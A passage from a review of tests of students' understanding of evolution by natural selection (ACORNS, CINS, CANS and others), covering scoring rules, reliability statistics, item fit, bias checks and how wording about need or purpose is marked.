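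Scorers then sort the answers into three kinds: scientific models, which contain key concepts and no misconceptions; mixed models, which contain both; and mistaken models, which contain only misconceptions. This separates a student who offers one correct idea from one who offers three correct ideas and two mistakes, who would both get the same total if mistakes were subtracted from correct ideas.

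This definition of "scientific" is lenient, though. An answer consisting only of "the spiny ones survived" qualifies, because it contains one key concept and no mistakes. A student who writes more has more chances to make a mistake that disqualifies the answer.

### One student with two diagnoses

Suppose a student gets two ACORNS questions about cacti. The first asks how a species with spines evolved from one without. She writes:

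*A few plants had a mutation that gave them small spines. Animals ate the other plants, so the spiny ones made more seeds, and their seedlings had spines too.*

The second asks how a species without spines evolved from one that had them:

*After the animals that ate the cactus died out, it stopped using its spines. They got smaller every generation until they were gone.*

The first answer contains three key concepts: a cause of variation (the mutation), unequal survival, and inheritance. The second contains none and attributes the loss to disuse.

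| Answer scored | Key concepts | Misconceptions | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spines gained | 3 | 0 | Scientific |
| Spines lost | 0 | 1 | Mistaken |
| Both, added together | 3 | 1 | Mixed |

A teacher who asked only the first question would think this student was ready for the next topic, while one who asked only the second would reteach variation and inheritance, which the student can already use. The ORI's scoring adds the answers together, which gives the student a mixed model that neither answer contains. She needs a lesson on how selection and mutation can remove a trait, preferably starting from her own first answer. If some cacti had grown fewer spines after the animals died out and put the saved material into seeds, her reasoning about spiny plants would have worked in reverse.

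Nehm, Beggrow and colleagues also concluded from their data that competence in one setting often did not indicate competence in another, and they urged biology teachers to test students on a wider range of examples.

### Agreement between scorers and with interviews

For the ORI, Nehm and Schonfeld reported the correlation between two scorers' totals, which can be high even when the scorers disagree about what an answer contains. The evidence for ACORNS is better. Federer and colleagues report kappas above 0.81, and Moharreri and colleagues report the same level for each of the nine ideas in the shorter version of the rubric. Their two scorers were an evolution expert and a doctoral student in biology education, who resolved their disagreements afterwards. A busy teacher working alone from the scoring guide might score less reliably.

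Scoring is also slow. Checking one answer for nine ideas took four minutes on average, and the 10,270 answers that Moharreri and colleagues assembled took about 685 hours. At that rate, one person would need 40 hours to score two answers from each student in a lecture course of 300.

*Measuring evolution learning* (2022) summarises a study by Beggrow and colleagues, who interviewed more than 100 students to test whether written answers reflect what students think. The ACORNS scores matched the interviews more closely than scores on a multiple-choice test did. The 2008 comparison of the ORI and the CINS included only 18 interviews, too few to answer this question.

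But the comparison again favours the written test. The interviewers asked ACORNS questions and followed up on the answers, and three of the four organisms they used (snail, lily and grape) had also appeared in the written set. Some agreement would come from the shared questions alone. The results would be more convincing if the interviewers had asked students to reason about selection in another way, such as by predicting what would happen to a population.

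Students also used a much wider range of key concepts in interviews than in writing. According to Federer and colleagues, women used an average of 2.6 different key concepts in writing and 4.7 in interviews, and men used 2.7 and 5.1. Some of the increase comes from the interviewer, because follow-up questions prompt people to say things they would otherwise leave out. Even so, a missing idea in an ACORNS answer is weak evidence that the student doesn't know it.

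In two groups that also took the CINS, the number of different key concepts in students' written answers correlated with their CINS scores at between 0.30 and 0.57, but the number of different misconceptions hardly correlated with those scores (−0.18 to 0.00). Federer and colleagues take this as support for the view that the CINS is a poor guide to misconceptions. They may be right, but four short answers give a student few chances to reveal a misconception, so the count may be unreliable, and an unreliable count would correlate weakly even with a good test.

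Some of the words students use are ambiguous. "The beetles adapted" can mean that individual beetles adjusted or that the population changed by selection. Rector and colleagues asked students what they had meant by such words. The students' answers confirmed the vast majority of the scorers' interpretations but showed that some were wrong. Opfer and colleagues found that ACORNS scores predicted students' later achievement in a college evolution course. This is useful evidence, but general ability or diligence could produce the same result. There is little evidence to help rule this out. The list of tests in *Concept inventories as a resource for teaching evolution* records evidence that ORI scores differ from measures of something else, but no such evidence for ACORNS.

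### Order, tiredness and length

Because ACORNS questions share a template, a student who answers four of them writes nearly the same explanation four times. A student who has just explained mutation, inheritance and survival for a snail may see little point in repeating the explanation for a mouse.

In a separate study published in 2015, Federer and colleagues used three versions of the test and found that the order of the questions affected scores. The effect was stronger when neighbouring questions had similar surface features. They recommended using two questions that differ as much as possible, such as one about an animal gaining a trait and one about a plant losing a trait.

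For longer tests, researchers can vary the order. Federer and colleagues gave different students the four questions in these sequences:

- 1, 2, 3, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 3, 4, 1, 2
- 4, 3, 2, 1

This arrangement is a Latin square, in which each question comes first for one group, second for another, and so on. Each of the four questions comes last for a quarter of the class, so any disadvantage from coming last affects them equally and their average scores can be compared. The arrangement doesn't remove the effect of order for an individual student, who still answers the questions in one order and may tire before the last.

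The same study found a high correlation between a student's score and the number of words written. This is a problem because a good explanation can be short. Length might reflect knowledge, because a student with more ideas needs more words for them, but it might also reflect patience. Men wrote an average of 25 words about the penguin and women 29. In answers this short, one extra clause can add a key concept.

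Motivation seems to have little effect on students' answers. *Measuring evolution learning* compared answers that counted towards the course grade with answers given for extra credit, and answers from the final exam with answers given up to two weeks later. The differences were small or absent. However, all the students got some credit, so the result doesn't show how students answer when they get no reward.

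### Gender and first language

A written test might favour students who write fluently. Federer and colleagues checked whether this led to differences between men and women and found little. In the set of questions about the snail, elm, penguin and rose, women used an average of 1.91 different key concepts and men 1.78, a difference that could be due to chance. After matching men and women by ability, the researchers found a difference on only two of the 12 questions, those about the prosimian and the penguin. Men used fewer key concepts on both, but the effects were below 0.2 of a standard deviation.

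In the set with the snail, grape, mouse and lily, men used an average of 2.01 different misconceptions and women 1.30, a moderate difference that did not recur in the other sets. The paper is also inconsistent about familiar organisms, reporting in one place that women used fewer misconceptions than men and in another that they used more. On this evidence ACORNS is roughly fair to both sexes, but a researcher comparing men and women should not rely on a single set of questions.

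The evidence about first language is narrower. Ha and Nehm (2016) found that spelling errors by students still learning English did not bias EvoGrader's scores. This result covers only spelling and one scoring method, so it leaves open whether these students write shorter answers or choose simpler words that scorers read as mistakes. This is worth checking because answer length correlates with score.

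### Error to remove or a result to report

Researchers can treat the effect of the example in two ways. Those who want to know how well a class understands natural selection will treat it as error. On this view, the cactus student has a single level of understanding, and each question gives a rough estimate of it, too high when the question is about gaining spines and too low when it is about losing them. The remedy is to ask about many organisms and average the results.

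How many questions this takes depends on how closely a student's answers agree. If the scores on any two questions correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k questions is:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose r is 0.4. A test with one question then has a reliability of 0.40, rising to 0.57 with two questions, 0.73 with four and 0.84 with eight. Eight questions would give a reasonably reliable score for one student, but few students would answer the eighth as carefully as the first, and each paper would take over half an hour to mark. The advice to ask only two questions makes sense for judging a class but leaves too much uncertainty about each student.

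Opfer and colleagues' theory supports the other view. If expertise partly means recognizing that cacti, penguins and snails pose the same problem, then a student whose explanation changes with the organism lacks something an expert has, and an average would hide it. *Measuring evolution learning* therefore includes a consistency score, which a student earns only by using key concepts and no misconceptions in answers to two dissimilar questions. The cactus student would fail, but so would a student who got both questions wrong, so the score needs to be read alongside the others.

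Nehm and Ha's results count against treating all the variation as error. Random error would raise scores on questions about lost traits as often as it lowered them, but students did worse on these questions in every comparison. A teacher can respond by teaching more examples of trait loss. However, the results don't show that any particular student has trouble with trait loss. A student who does badly on one question about a rose losing a trait may be confused about trait loss or about plants, or may have been tired. Only further questions about other losses and other plants could distinguish between these explanations.

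Nehm and Schonfeld's warning about unequal pairs of CINS questions also applies to ACORNS. Two questions with the same frame are not necessarily equivalent, so someone has to test them on students before a teacher uses one at the start of a course and the other at the end.

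## Later multiple-choice tests and stricter validation, 2010 to 2026

The developers of the CINS put most of their work into its wrong options, but the usual statistics treat an answer only as right or wrong. Battisti, Hanegan and colleagues analysed every option separately in *Using Item Response Theory to Conduct a Distracter Analysis* (2010). They used answers from 1,192 non-majors at the end of an introductory course, apparently the same answers Battisti had analysed in 2004. They estimated each student's level of understanding from the whole test, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They then fitted a curve for each option showing how likely students at each level were to choose it.

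A good distractor attracts students with little understanding and becomes less popular as understanding grows. On the two questions about the origin of variation, the option that explains change by need became more popular as understanding rose to a level between 40 and 50 on the scale, while the correct option became less popular. The correct option was the most popular only above about 55. A student slightly below average was therefore less likely to be right than a much weaker one, who may have been guessing. If students pass through a stage of explaining everything by need, a class's scores could fall as its understanding improves. But the study tested each student only once, so it can't show whether they do.

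Some distractors attracted very few students. In question 2, on natural resources, no more than 10% of students at any level chose the option that the islands always have enough food and water. This helps explain why question 2 was the easiest on the test, a standard deviation easier than its partner, question 14. Nehm and Schonfeld had found a similar gap between these two questions, so the gap probably comes from the questions themselves. The two questions on population stability, which had been 36 points apart in Nehm and Schonfeld's class, were similarly difficult here.

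Battisti and colleagues also suspected problems with the wording of several questions. The correct answer to question 7, on inheritance, contains the phrase "genetically determined", which may give it away. The questions on the origin of species never define a species, so some students may have thought of the finches as varieties of one species, like breeds of dog. These are reasonable guesses, but only interviews could confirm them.

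Other researchers shortened the test or gave it to new groups. In 2011 Andrews, Kalinowski and Leonard used only ten of the 20 questions, according to Mead and colleagues. Halving the test should lower its reliability from 0.64, the higher of the two 2002 results, to about 0.47.

The full test also worked differently in a high school whose pupils were mostly Latino and from poor families. A principal components analysis of 339 pupils' answers did not reproduce the groups of questions found in 2002, so a teacher there would have had little reason to read the results as scores for ten separate concepts.

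### Anteaters, whales, cacti and mosquitoes

Kalinowski and Leonard then wrote a new test with Taper. *Development and Validation of the Conceptual Assessment of Natural Selection (CANS)* (2016) presented its 24 multiple-choice questions for introductory college courses. Eight questions are about anteaters, six about bowhead whales, six about saguaro cacti and four about mosquitoes. According to *Illuminating the complexities of conflict with evolution*, the three researchers grouped the questions by organism so that students would reason in several settings and meet each misconception where it is most tempting. For example, it is easy to think that stretching made an anteater's tongue longer.

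The questions cover five concepts:

| Concept | Animal questions | Cactus questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 2 | 1 | Would ten healthy male anteaters differ in their bones, livers and saliva? |
| Inheritance | 4 | 0 | If an anteater strains to extend her tongue, will her young have longer ones? |
| Mutation | 3 | 1 | Why did the first anteater with long claws have them? |
| Selection | 3 | 2 | What happens to the anteaters when a disease kills most of the ants? |
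| Evolution, which combines the other four | 6 | 2 | How did the whales evolve thick skulls? |

The CANS addresses several of the complaints about the CINS. At least seven wrong options on the CANS explain a trait by use, disuse or effort, compared with two on the CINS. They include whales that worked to stay warm and cacti that worked hard to grow long roots. The eight questions on evolution also partly test whether students can combine ideas into one explanation, although students still only have to recognise that explanation.

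The cacti matter because Heredia and colleagues found that high-school students did worse on multiple-choice questions about plants. But the examples remain unbalanced. *Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* (2024) counts only five questions that clearly concern gaining or losing a trait, and none about a plant losing one. The passage on cacti mentions that the leaves of the saguaro's ancestors evolved into spines, but none of the questions is about how the plants lost their leaves.

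Before analyzing the test statistically, Kalinowski and colleagues had a panel of experts review the questions. The panel judged them relevant to natural selection and thought they generally sampled the intended concepts well. Interviews with students indicated that their answers reflected how they were thinking.

The team then fitted a model that extends the Rasch model with two more quantities for each question:

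chance of a right answer = c + (1 − c) × e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The new quantity a describes how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and c is the chance that a student with almost no understanding answers correctly. If a is 1 and c is 0, the formula becomes the Rasch model. If students guess blindly among three options, c is about 0.33.

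In a sample of 218 students, 18 of the 24 questions fitted a single scale of understanding well. All three questions on variation and three of the five on selection fitted less well. Two of the selection questions fitted better when the team analysed selection separately, but the sample was too small to show whether the test measures one ability or several.

Cronbach's alpha for the CANS was 0.87 before the course and 0.86 after, far above the 0.58 and 0.64 of the original CINS trial. The average score rose from 47% to 71%, so the CANS also met Nehm and Schonfeld's demand for evidence that scores improve with teaching. Mead and colleagues estimate that 88% of the variance in scores came from differences in understanding, though this estimate treats whatever the questions have in common as understanding.

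### Stricter statistics and more students

*Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* reports a much larger trial of the test. Over 14 semesters at one American research university, students took it online at the start and end of an introductory course. The analysis covered 6,500 tests from before the course and 6,376 from after it. The average score rose from 10.9 to 15.3 out of 24, and reliability was between 0.78 and 0.81. The questions clustered around medium difficulty, so the test measured the strongest and weakest students less precisely.

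The researchers used the plain Rasch model and treated any question that did not fit the model as a fault in the test. One measure of fit, called outfit, averages how surprising the answers are. If a student's predicted chance of success is p, a right answer counts (1 − p)/p and a wrong one p/(1 − p). When students behave as the model predicts, the average is 1. The researchers accepted values from 0.7 to 1.3 and regarded values above 2 as damaging.

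Before the course, three questions were too erratic:

- Question 6 (outfit 2.17) describes anteaters in a reserve with plenty of ants and few predators, where numbers stay the same for 20 years. Students should infer that the adults compete and many young die.
- Question 12 (2.22) asks for the graph that shows how the whale population will recover after hunting.
- Question 20 (1.55) asks how far chance determines whether cacti produce seedlings.

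*Measuring undergraduate evolution learning using the CANS* suggests that these questions also test knowledge of what counts as evidence in science, how to read graphs, and what a seedling is. In question 6, 36% of students at the start of the course chose the option saying that nobody could know without observing the anteaters. That could be scientific caution rather than a misconception about selection. Even after the course, only 29% answered correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

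Guessing is another possible explanation. If the model predicts that weak students have a 12% chance of getting a hard question right, each right answer counts 7.3 and each wrong one 0.14. If these students guess among three options and a third of them are right, the average is about 2.5, however well the question is written. Questions 6 and 20 both have three options. However, the same three questions also had problems under the 2016 model, which allowed for guessing, so guessing is unlikely to be the whole reason.

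Question 13 has a different fault. It asks why whales differ in swimming speed, and the intended answer cites differences in nutrition and exercise and says that "each whale has different genes". Strictly, whales of one species have the same genes but different versions of them, called alleles. About two-thirds of the class chose the intended answer both before and after the course, although the course explicitly taught the role of genes and environment. The researchers think that teaching the difference between genes and alleles may have cancelled out the expected gain. An expert panel had approved the question in 2016, so expert review can miss wording that gives a careful student reason to reject the intended answer.

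They also objected to testing competition and population growth at all, because natural selection can happen without either. In the beetle population, for instance, the birds could make brown more common even if the beetles had unlimited food. *Following Darwin's footsteps* (2021), which evaluates a lesson for elementary-school pupils, likewise replaces "competition" and "limited resources" (one of the ten CINS concepts) with the broader idea of selective pressure.

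For answers given after the course, a model with five separate abilities fitted better than one with a single ability, but scores for the separate concepts were too unreliable to use. The small number of questions per concept explains much of this. If a 24-question test has a reliability of 0.80, a test with three equally good questions should have a reliability of only 0.33, and one with eight should have 0.57. A teacher can therefore use the total score but should be wary of a separate score for variation based on three questions.

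### How anteaters lost their teeth

Fewer than half of the students in the 2024 trial answered question 7 correctly after the course. In the set of questions that Kalinowski and colleagues published, it asks what caused anteaters to lose the teeth their ancestors had. In brief, the options are:

- A. They did not use teeth to eat ants.
- B. They could survive and raise young without teeth.
- C. Toothless anteaters had more young than those with teeth.
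- D. It was entirely due to chance.
- E. Nobody can say, because too many factors are involved.

The intended answer is clearly C, the only option that describes how toothless anteaters became more common through selection. Option A attributes the change to use and disuse. Option B, that anteaters could manage without teeth, is the most instructive because it is probably true but doesn't explain how the teeth disappeared. A student who thinks that organisms keep what they need and lose the rest will find it a complete explanation.

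A student who knows more biology may hesitate too. If teeth made no difference to survival, selection would no longer remove mutations that spoiled them, and such mutations could accumulate over many generations. Toothless anteaters would then have had as many young as the others, not more, so C would be false. The passage gives no evidence either way. Probably few introductory students reason like this, but the question would be a poor one for an advanced class.

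Question 24 avoids this difficulty by asking about mosquitoes that lose their resistance to an insecticide within a few years after spraying stops. Accumulated mutations would rarely remove resistance from a whole population so quickly, so lower survival among resistant mosquitoes is by far the best explanation.

### When selection is not the answer

Chance can change a population even when no trait has an advantage, a process called genetic drift. Suppose that five green and five brown beetles hatch on an island where birds hunt by smell, and four beetles survive at random. Of the 210 possible sets of four survivors, 100 contain two beetles of each colour, so there is a 52% chance that the brown share will change in a single generation. There is about a 5% chance that one colour will vanish. If the population instead began with 500 green and 500 brown beetles and 330 survived, the brown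 share would typically change by only about two percentage points.

The CINS and the CANS were not designed to test this idea, and a student could do well on either without knowing it. Three CANS questions offer chance as the explanation for how a trait spread or disappeared, and it is always the wrong answer. A student who always looks for the option in which some individuals leave more offspring will score well, and may conclude that selection explains all evolution.

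Many students seem to believe something close to this. In a Mexican study, *Understanding and acceptance of the theory of evolution in high school students* (2023), only 26% of students correctly identified natural selection as one of several mechanisms of evolution, the lowest result on the ten-question Knowledge of Evolution Exam. The figure comes from a single question, and Mead and colleagues had found no published evidence of the exam's validity or reliability.

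The Genetic Drift Inventory, published in 2014, has 22 statements that students mark as true or false. Furrow and Hsu (2019) note that four of them concern the belief that selection is the main cause of evolutionary change. Students who guess every answer will score 11 on average, and about 70% of them will score from 9 to 13.

When students took the inventory twice, their scores correlated at 0.82. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 across groups. The inventory's developers recommended it mainly for advanced courses in evolution. *Testing validity inferences for Genetic Drift Inventory scores using Rasch modeling* (2018) extended the checks to 336 advanced biology majors in a different region. It also used four equivalent versions of the inventory to examine whether the order of the statements affects the answers. Federer and colleagues had found an order effect with ACORNS.

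ACORNS scorers can also give credit for drift, but the questions do not force students to consider it.

### The standards review of 2019

Mead and colleagues examined 13 tests of the understanding or acceptance of evolution and the evidence published with each of them. They looked for the kinds of evidence that professional standards for testing recommend. Their results give these counts:

| Evidence | Question it answers | Tests, out of 13 |
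|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the subject? | 11 |
| Thinking | Do students choose answers for the intended reasons? | 6 |
| Internal structure | Do the questions group together as intended? | 5 |
| Relation to other measures | Do scores agree with other evidence about the same students? | 3 |
| Generalisation | Do scores mean the same in different groups? | 1 |
| Consequences | Does using the scores help or harm anyone? | 0 |
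| Internal consistency | Do answers to different questions agree? | 10 |
| Stability | Do students get similar scores on another occasion? | 4 |

The common kinds of evidence are easy to collect. A few colleagues can review the content in an afternoon, and software can calculate alpha from answers researchers already have. Evidence about how students think requires interviews, and evidence of generalisation requires data from several groups. The counts also slightly understate the evidence, because the review's table does not credit the CANS with evidence of internal structure, although the review's text describes the test's item response analysis.

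Researchers who reused the tests seldom supplied the missing evidence. Mead and colleagues found 182 studies that used at least one of the tests. They counted 31 publications for the CINS, most of which gave it to a new population, changed it or did both. In their table, they list only two of these as providing new evidence of reliability and two as providing new evidence of validity. They mention a few more in the text, including a Greek study that repeated the components analysis, but most researchers evidently relied on the evidence from California. Nobody had yet reused the CANS.

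In the 2024 CANS trial, men and white students started with higher scores, but all groups gained about the same amount from the course. Such averages can't show whether a question is biased, because students may have had unequal schooling. Checking for bias requires comparing students of similar ability, as Federer and colleagues did with ACORNS. *EcoEvo-MAPS* (2018), which covers ecology and evolution, included this kind of analysis in a trial with 3,237 students at 22 institutions.

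### Choosing between the three tests

| | CINS | CANS | ACORNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 20 multiple-choice questions | 24 multiple-choice questions | Any number of written explanations |
| Organisms | Finches, guppies, lizards | Anteaters, whales, cacti, mosquitoes | Any, including plants and bacteria |
| Coverage | Ten concepts, including population growth and the origin of species | Variation, inheritance, mutation, selection and how they combine | Whichever key concepts and misconceptions students use, possibly including drift |
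| Consistency | 0.58–0.64 in 2002, 0.78 in 2008 | 0.86–0.87 in 2016, 0.78–0.81 in 2024 | Alpha of 0.77 for key concepts and 0.67 for misconceptions; kappas above 0.81 between trained scorers |
| Other evidence | Expert review, a few interviews, components that differ between groups | Expert review, interviews, item response analyses, higher scores after teaching | Interviews with over 100 students, comparison with the CINS |
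| Main weakness | Unequal pairs of questions, no plants | A few faulty questions, none on trait loss in plants | Slow scoring, answers that depend on the example |
| Best use | Comparison with earlier CINS results | Measuring a large introductory class before and after teaching | Finding out how students explain a change and which ideas they combine |

For a large class, the CANS is a better multiple-choice test than the CINS, unless the teacher wants to compare the results with older ones. Neither is ideal for advanced students. *Level Up* recommended the ORI over the CINS for upper-division courses, and the CANS has too few hard questions to distinguish well among the best students, even in an introductory course.

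OpenEvo, a project that develops open teaching tools, describes a newer test in which the best kind of explanation varies between cases. Its six cases include natural selection, sexual selection and the effects of animals' own behaviour. In five of them, the best answer combines several causes, and in the sixth it rules out the organisms' own agency as a cause. A student can't get every case right by choosing the same kind of answer each time, but the project still has to show that the test works.

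### Tests for children

Young children can't read the long options on the CINS, so Adler, Fiedler and colleagues developed an interview for them, the Conceptual Assessment of Children's Ideas about Evolution (*Introducing CACIE*, 2025). It has 20 questions on ten concepts, grouped under variation, inheritance and selection. An interviewer can ask the same questions about any of six animals and plants. ACORNS also varies the organism while keeping the question the same, but for older students.

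The team tested it with 85 children, 14 of whom took it twice. Fourteen is too few to measure stability well. Even if the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.47 to 0.93. Interviewing each child also takes an adult's time, and a helpful interviewer can accidentally supply an idea, as happened with one student in the CINS interviews.

### Published questions and tests at home

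All 24 CANS questions are free to download, which helps teachers but also allows students to look them up. In the 2024 trial, students took the test in their own time, with instructions not to use the internet, books or other people. Anyone who made an honest effort got full credit, so students had little to gain by cheating. The researchers excluded students who had a perfect score before the course or finished in under ten minutes. These rules would not catch a student who copied answers slowly from a chatbot, especially at the end of the course, when a perfect score could be the result of learning.

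Scores did not rise steadily over the 14 semesters. This is weak evidence that chatbots do not raise scores, because most of those semesters must have come before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

The effect on a class average depends on how many students cheat. Suppose that 5% of the class use a chatbot for the final test only and score 24 when they would otherwise have scored 15. The average rises by 0.45 points, about a tenth of the 4.4-point gain in the trial. To produce the whole gain in a class that had learned nothing, about a third of the students would have to cheat. A little cheating would therefore not overturn the finding that students learned from the course, but it could easily obscure a half-point difference between two teaching methods. It would also make an individual student's score worthless as evidence of the student's understanding.

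Supervising the test is the simplest protection. New questions would stop students from finding existing answers, but not from asking a chatbot. Each new question would also need trials before anyone could compare its results with results from the old questions.

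## How answers that appeal to need or purpose are scored

Some wrong options on the CINS appeal to need, and a student either chooses one or doesn't. Written explanations are harder to score. A student who writes "Cheetahs became fast because they needed to catch prey" may mean that the need produced the speed, which is false. She may instead be using shorthand for the idea that slow cheetahs starved and fast ones bred, which is a fair summary of natural selection. Her mark depends on which meaning the scorer assumes.

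### The rules for need, goal and "adapt"

In the shorter version of the ACORNS rubric, scorers look for three misconceptions, which *EvoGrader* labels "need/goal", "use/disuse" and "adapt/acclimation". They score each one 1 if it appears in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A single phrase is enough for a 1, and there is no separate score for uncertain cases.

In one of the paper's scored answers, a student wrote that cacti without spines "had to have developed spines over time", which the scorers marked as adapt/acclimation. The student added that the spines were there "to prevent itself from harm", which was marked as need/goal. The same answer earned three key concepts: unequal survival (the spines became favourable), inheritance (the cacti passed them on) and limited resources (there were threats in the environment). The scorers evidently interpret limited resources broadly. With three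 key concepts and two misconceptions, the answer counts as a mixed model.

The scorers' reading is the more natural one, because the student never says that some cacti already had spines when the threats appeared. Both misconception marks can still be disputed. "Had to have developed" may express only an inference, as in "the train had to have left by then", and the phrase about preventing harm might describe the advantage that made spines favourable.

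The phrases "had to" and "so that" were crucial when the EvoGrader team built the part of the program that detects need and goal. The program learned from answers that human scorers had marked, so these phrases must often have appeared in answers marked for need. But neither phrase always expresses a need. In "birds ate the green beetles, so that brown ones became more common", "so that" introduces a result.

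"Adapt" needs its own scoring rule because it has two meanings. In *"Force-Talk" in Evolutionary Explanation*, Nehm, Rector and Ha (2010) had scorers separate "adapting (i.e., acclimating)" by individuals from "adaptation" of the population. They grouped the first with goals, needs and use, and listed the second separately. A scorer can apply this rule only if the student's intended meaning is clear from the answer, which it isn't in "The cheetahs adapted to faster prey."

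The grouping also affects the totals. The cactus answer has two misconceptions under the ACORNS rubric, need and adapting, but the 2010 scheme would put both under one heading. Averages from the two schemes are therefore not comparable, even for the same answers.

### Need among the wrong options of the CINS

Anderson and colleagues made the decision about need when they wrote the distractors. Their plan of the test links ten of the 60 wrong options to need or intention:

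| Misconception | Wrong options |
|---|---|
| Mutations are intentional: an organism tries, needs or wants to change | 6A, 6D, 19A, 19B |
| Organisms become new species because they try, want or need to | 8C, 8D, 20A, 20D |
| Mutations occur to meet the needs of the population | 4D, 13D |

According to the plan, all ten present need or intention as a cause rather than just saying that a trait is useful. The correct option is also on the page, so a student who uses "need" loosely can see a better description of what she means and choose it. Choosing a need option on the CINS is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of a misconception than writing "need" in an essay.

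The plan groups trying, wanting and needing together, but students may distinguish them. Kim, the student who called "need" the key word in a finch question, contrasted it with "want". She reasoned that a bird that only wants a certain food might get it next week, but one that needs it will die, so she was describing what the bird requires to survive rather than what it wishes for. Barnes, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Teleological reasoning, not acceptance of evolution, impacts students’ ability to learn*, also distinguish explanations by need from explanations by what an organism wants. A CINS total for "intentional" mutations includes both, so it overstates how many students think that animals plan their own evolution.

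### Four answers about cheetahs

Suppose four students answer Bishop and Anderson's question about how cheetahs became fast:

- **Need as cause:** *Cheetahs needed to catch faster prey, so they grew longer legs and became fast.*
- **Past selection:** *Cheetahs are fast in order to catch prey. Some of their ancestors ran faster than others, caught more and raised more cubs, and the cubs inherited their speed.*
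- **Mixed:** *Cheetahs had to run faster to eat, so mutations for speed appeared. The cheetahs with these mutations had more cubs.*
- **Ambiguous:** *Cheetahs became fast in order to catch prey.*

A strict scorer marks need/goal wherever the wording expresses a purpose, while a lenient scorer marks it only when the student gives need or purpose as the cause of the change.

| Answer | Key concepts | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer |
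|---|---|---|---|
| Need as cause | None | Need/goal: mistaken model | Need/goal: mistaken model |
| Past selection | Variation, inheritance, unequal survival | Need/goal: mixed model | No misconception: scientific model |
| Mixed | Variation, unequal survival | Need/goal: mixed model | Need/goal: mixed model |
| Ambiguous | None | Need/goal: mistaken model | No misconception: no model |

Both scorers find a misconception in the two answers that treat need as a cause, but only the strict scorer finds one in the best answer and the shortest answer. The strict scorer therefore reports that all four students have a misconception, while the lenient scorer reports two. If each class had a different scorer, a researcher comparing them could find a difference that came entirely from the scoring.

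Scorers may also disagree about other marks. The phrase "grew longer legs" could count as acclimation as well as need. A scorer who treats any mention of prey as a reference to limited resources would credit the first answer with a key concept, and so classify it as a mixed model instead of a mistaken one.

Training reduces such differences. The two scorers of EvoGrader's collection of answers reached a kappa above 0.81 for every idea, including need/goal. But a kappa of 0.81 could still leave them disagreeing on about a quarter of the answers that either of them marked for need. Suppose each marks need in 20 answers out of 100. They would agree on 68 answers by chance, and on about 94 with a kappa of 0.81. Both would mark need in 17 answers, and only one of them would in another six. Many of those six would probably be ambiguous.

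A high kappa also doesn't show which rule is right, because two strict scorers would agree perfectly on the four cheetah answers, and so would two lenient ones. Computer scoring doesn't provide a neutral standard either. *Comparing Human and Automated Evaluation of Open-Ended Student Responses* (2016) reports that the program EvoGrader found fewer naive ideas than human raters did.

### From the wording to the reasoning

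The case for strict scoring starts from the question the student was asked. It can be set out in four steps:

1. The question is how biologists would explain a change, so a student's answer names what she takes to be the cause.
2. In "because they needed to catch prey", the student names a need.
3. A student who knew that unequal survival was the cause would have mentioned it.
4. The student therefore thinks that the need produced the speed.

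The second step works well for "because they needed to" but less well for "in order to", which states the function of speed but doesn't explain how cheetahs came to have it. The third step is the weakest because short written answers often omit ideas that students would mention in an interview.

The conclusion could still be right most of the time, even if the argument for it has gaps. The best way to find out is to ask students what they meant.

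### What students meant by their words

*Lexical Ambiguity in Evolutionary Discourse* (2011) examines students' use of five words: "pressure", "select", "adapt", "need" and "must". All five have everyday meanings that differ from the ones biologists intend. In everyday use, a hiker adapts to the cold by putting on a coat, and a shopper selects an apple. Biology majors wrote 1,282 explanations, and 81% of the students used at least one of the five words without prompting. A rule that penalised the words themselves would mark down all of those students, including the ones who used the words correctly.

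The scorers judged most of the explanations inaccurate. A computer system then asked the students to explain the words they had used. The accuracy judgment changed for a sizeable minority of answers, and the follow-up was most useful for answers that were ambiguous at first.

So a scorer who suspects a misconception will usually be right. That is reassuring for someone who wants the average for a large class, but the scorer may still misjudge the student who wrote the ambiguous answer about cheetahs. The follow-up can also mislead, because a student asked to explain the word "need" may notice the problem and give a better account than she first had in mind.

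The 2010 study by Nehm and colleagues shows how much a single word can cover. They collected about 1,000 explanations from 266 biology majors near the end of a course. Whenever a student used "pressure" or "force", the software asked what the student meant and how the idea fitted into the explanation. The replies gave pressure several different roles:

- Some students thought of pressure as a push that makes a species change, and a few added that without pressure nothing would evolve.
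- For others, pressure created a need. One wrote that "the need for food forced the birds to develop the ability to fly".
- Some thought that pressure caused the mutations.
- Others gave a scientific account, in which a pressure is a condition such as drought or predation that lets some individuals survive more often than others.

Students used these words in 21.5% of their answers about gained traits, and the scorers judged about a third of those answers accurate. For lost traits, the figures were 12.4% and about a quarter. Accepting or rejecting every use of "pressure" would therefore have misscored many answers, though rejecting every use would have produced fewer errors.

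The students had also met the word in class. Their lecturer referred to pressures in 12 of 18 lectures, and their textbook used the term repeatedly without defining it. A student who writes "pressure" may therefore only be repeating a word from the course.

Interviews can settle such doubts quickly. Mark, who scored highest of Anderson and colleagues' seven volunteers, said that a parrot's beak and claws had "probably adapted" to opening pine cones. The interviewer asked whether that individual bird had changed. "Not this individual," Mark replied, and explained that the species had probably evolved over time. If he had given his first answer in writing, a strict scorer could have marked "adapted" as acclimation.

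### Experts who write the same way

Experts also use teleological wording, so it is not a reliable sign of a misconception. Anderson and colleagues (2002) cite Jungwirth's finding that experts as well as novices often talk as if organisms had purposes. One of their examples is the statement that cacti developed tough skin "because it was needed to minimize water loss". Under the strict rule, a botanist who wrote this would get a mark for need.

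Anderson and colleagues presume that the experts are speaking metaphorically, though they add that experts sometimes confuse themselves. This is reasonable because a botanist can give the full explanation on request. But readers then interpret the same sentence differently depending on who wrote it. A scorer who doesn't know the writer has to assume the meaning that is usual for the group, and among students in introductory courses that meaning is the mistaken one.

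Jungwirth's results and Tamir and Zohar's interviews conflict on how literally students take such wording. A student who accepts a printed statement about purpose therefore gives weaker evidence of a misconception than one who explains a change by need in their own words.

### Kampourakis's objection

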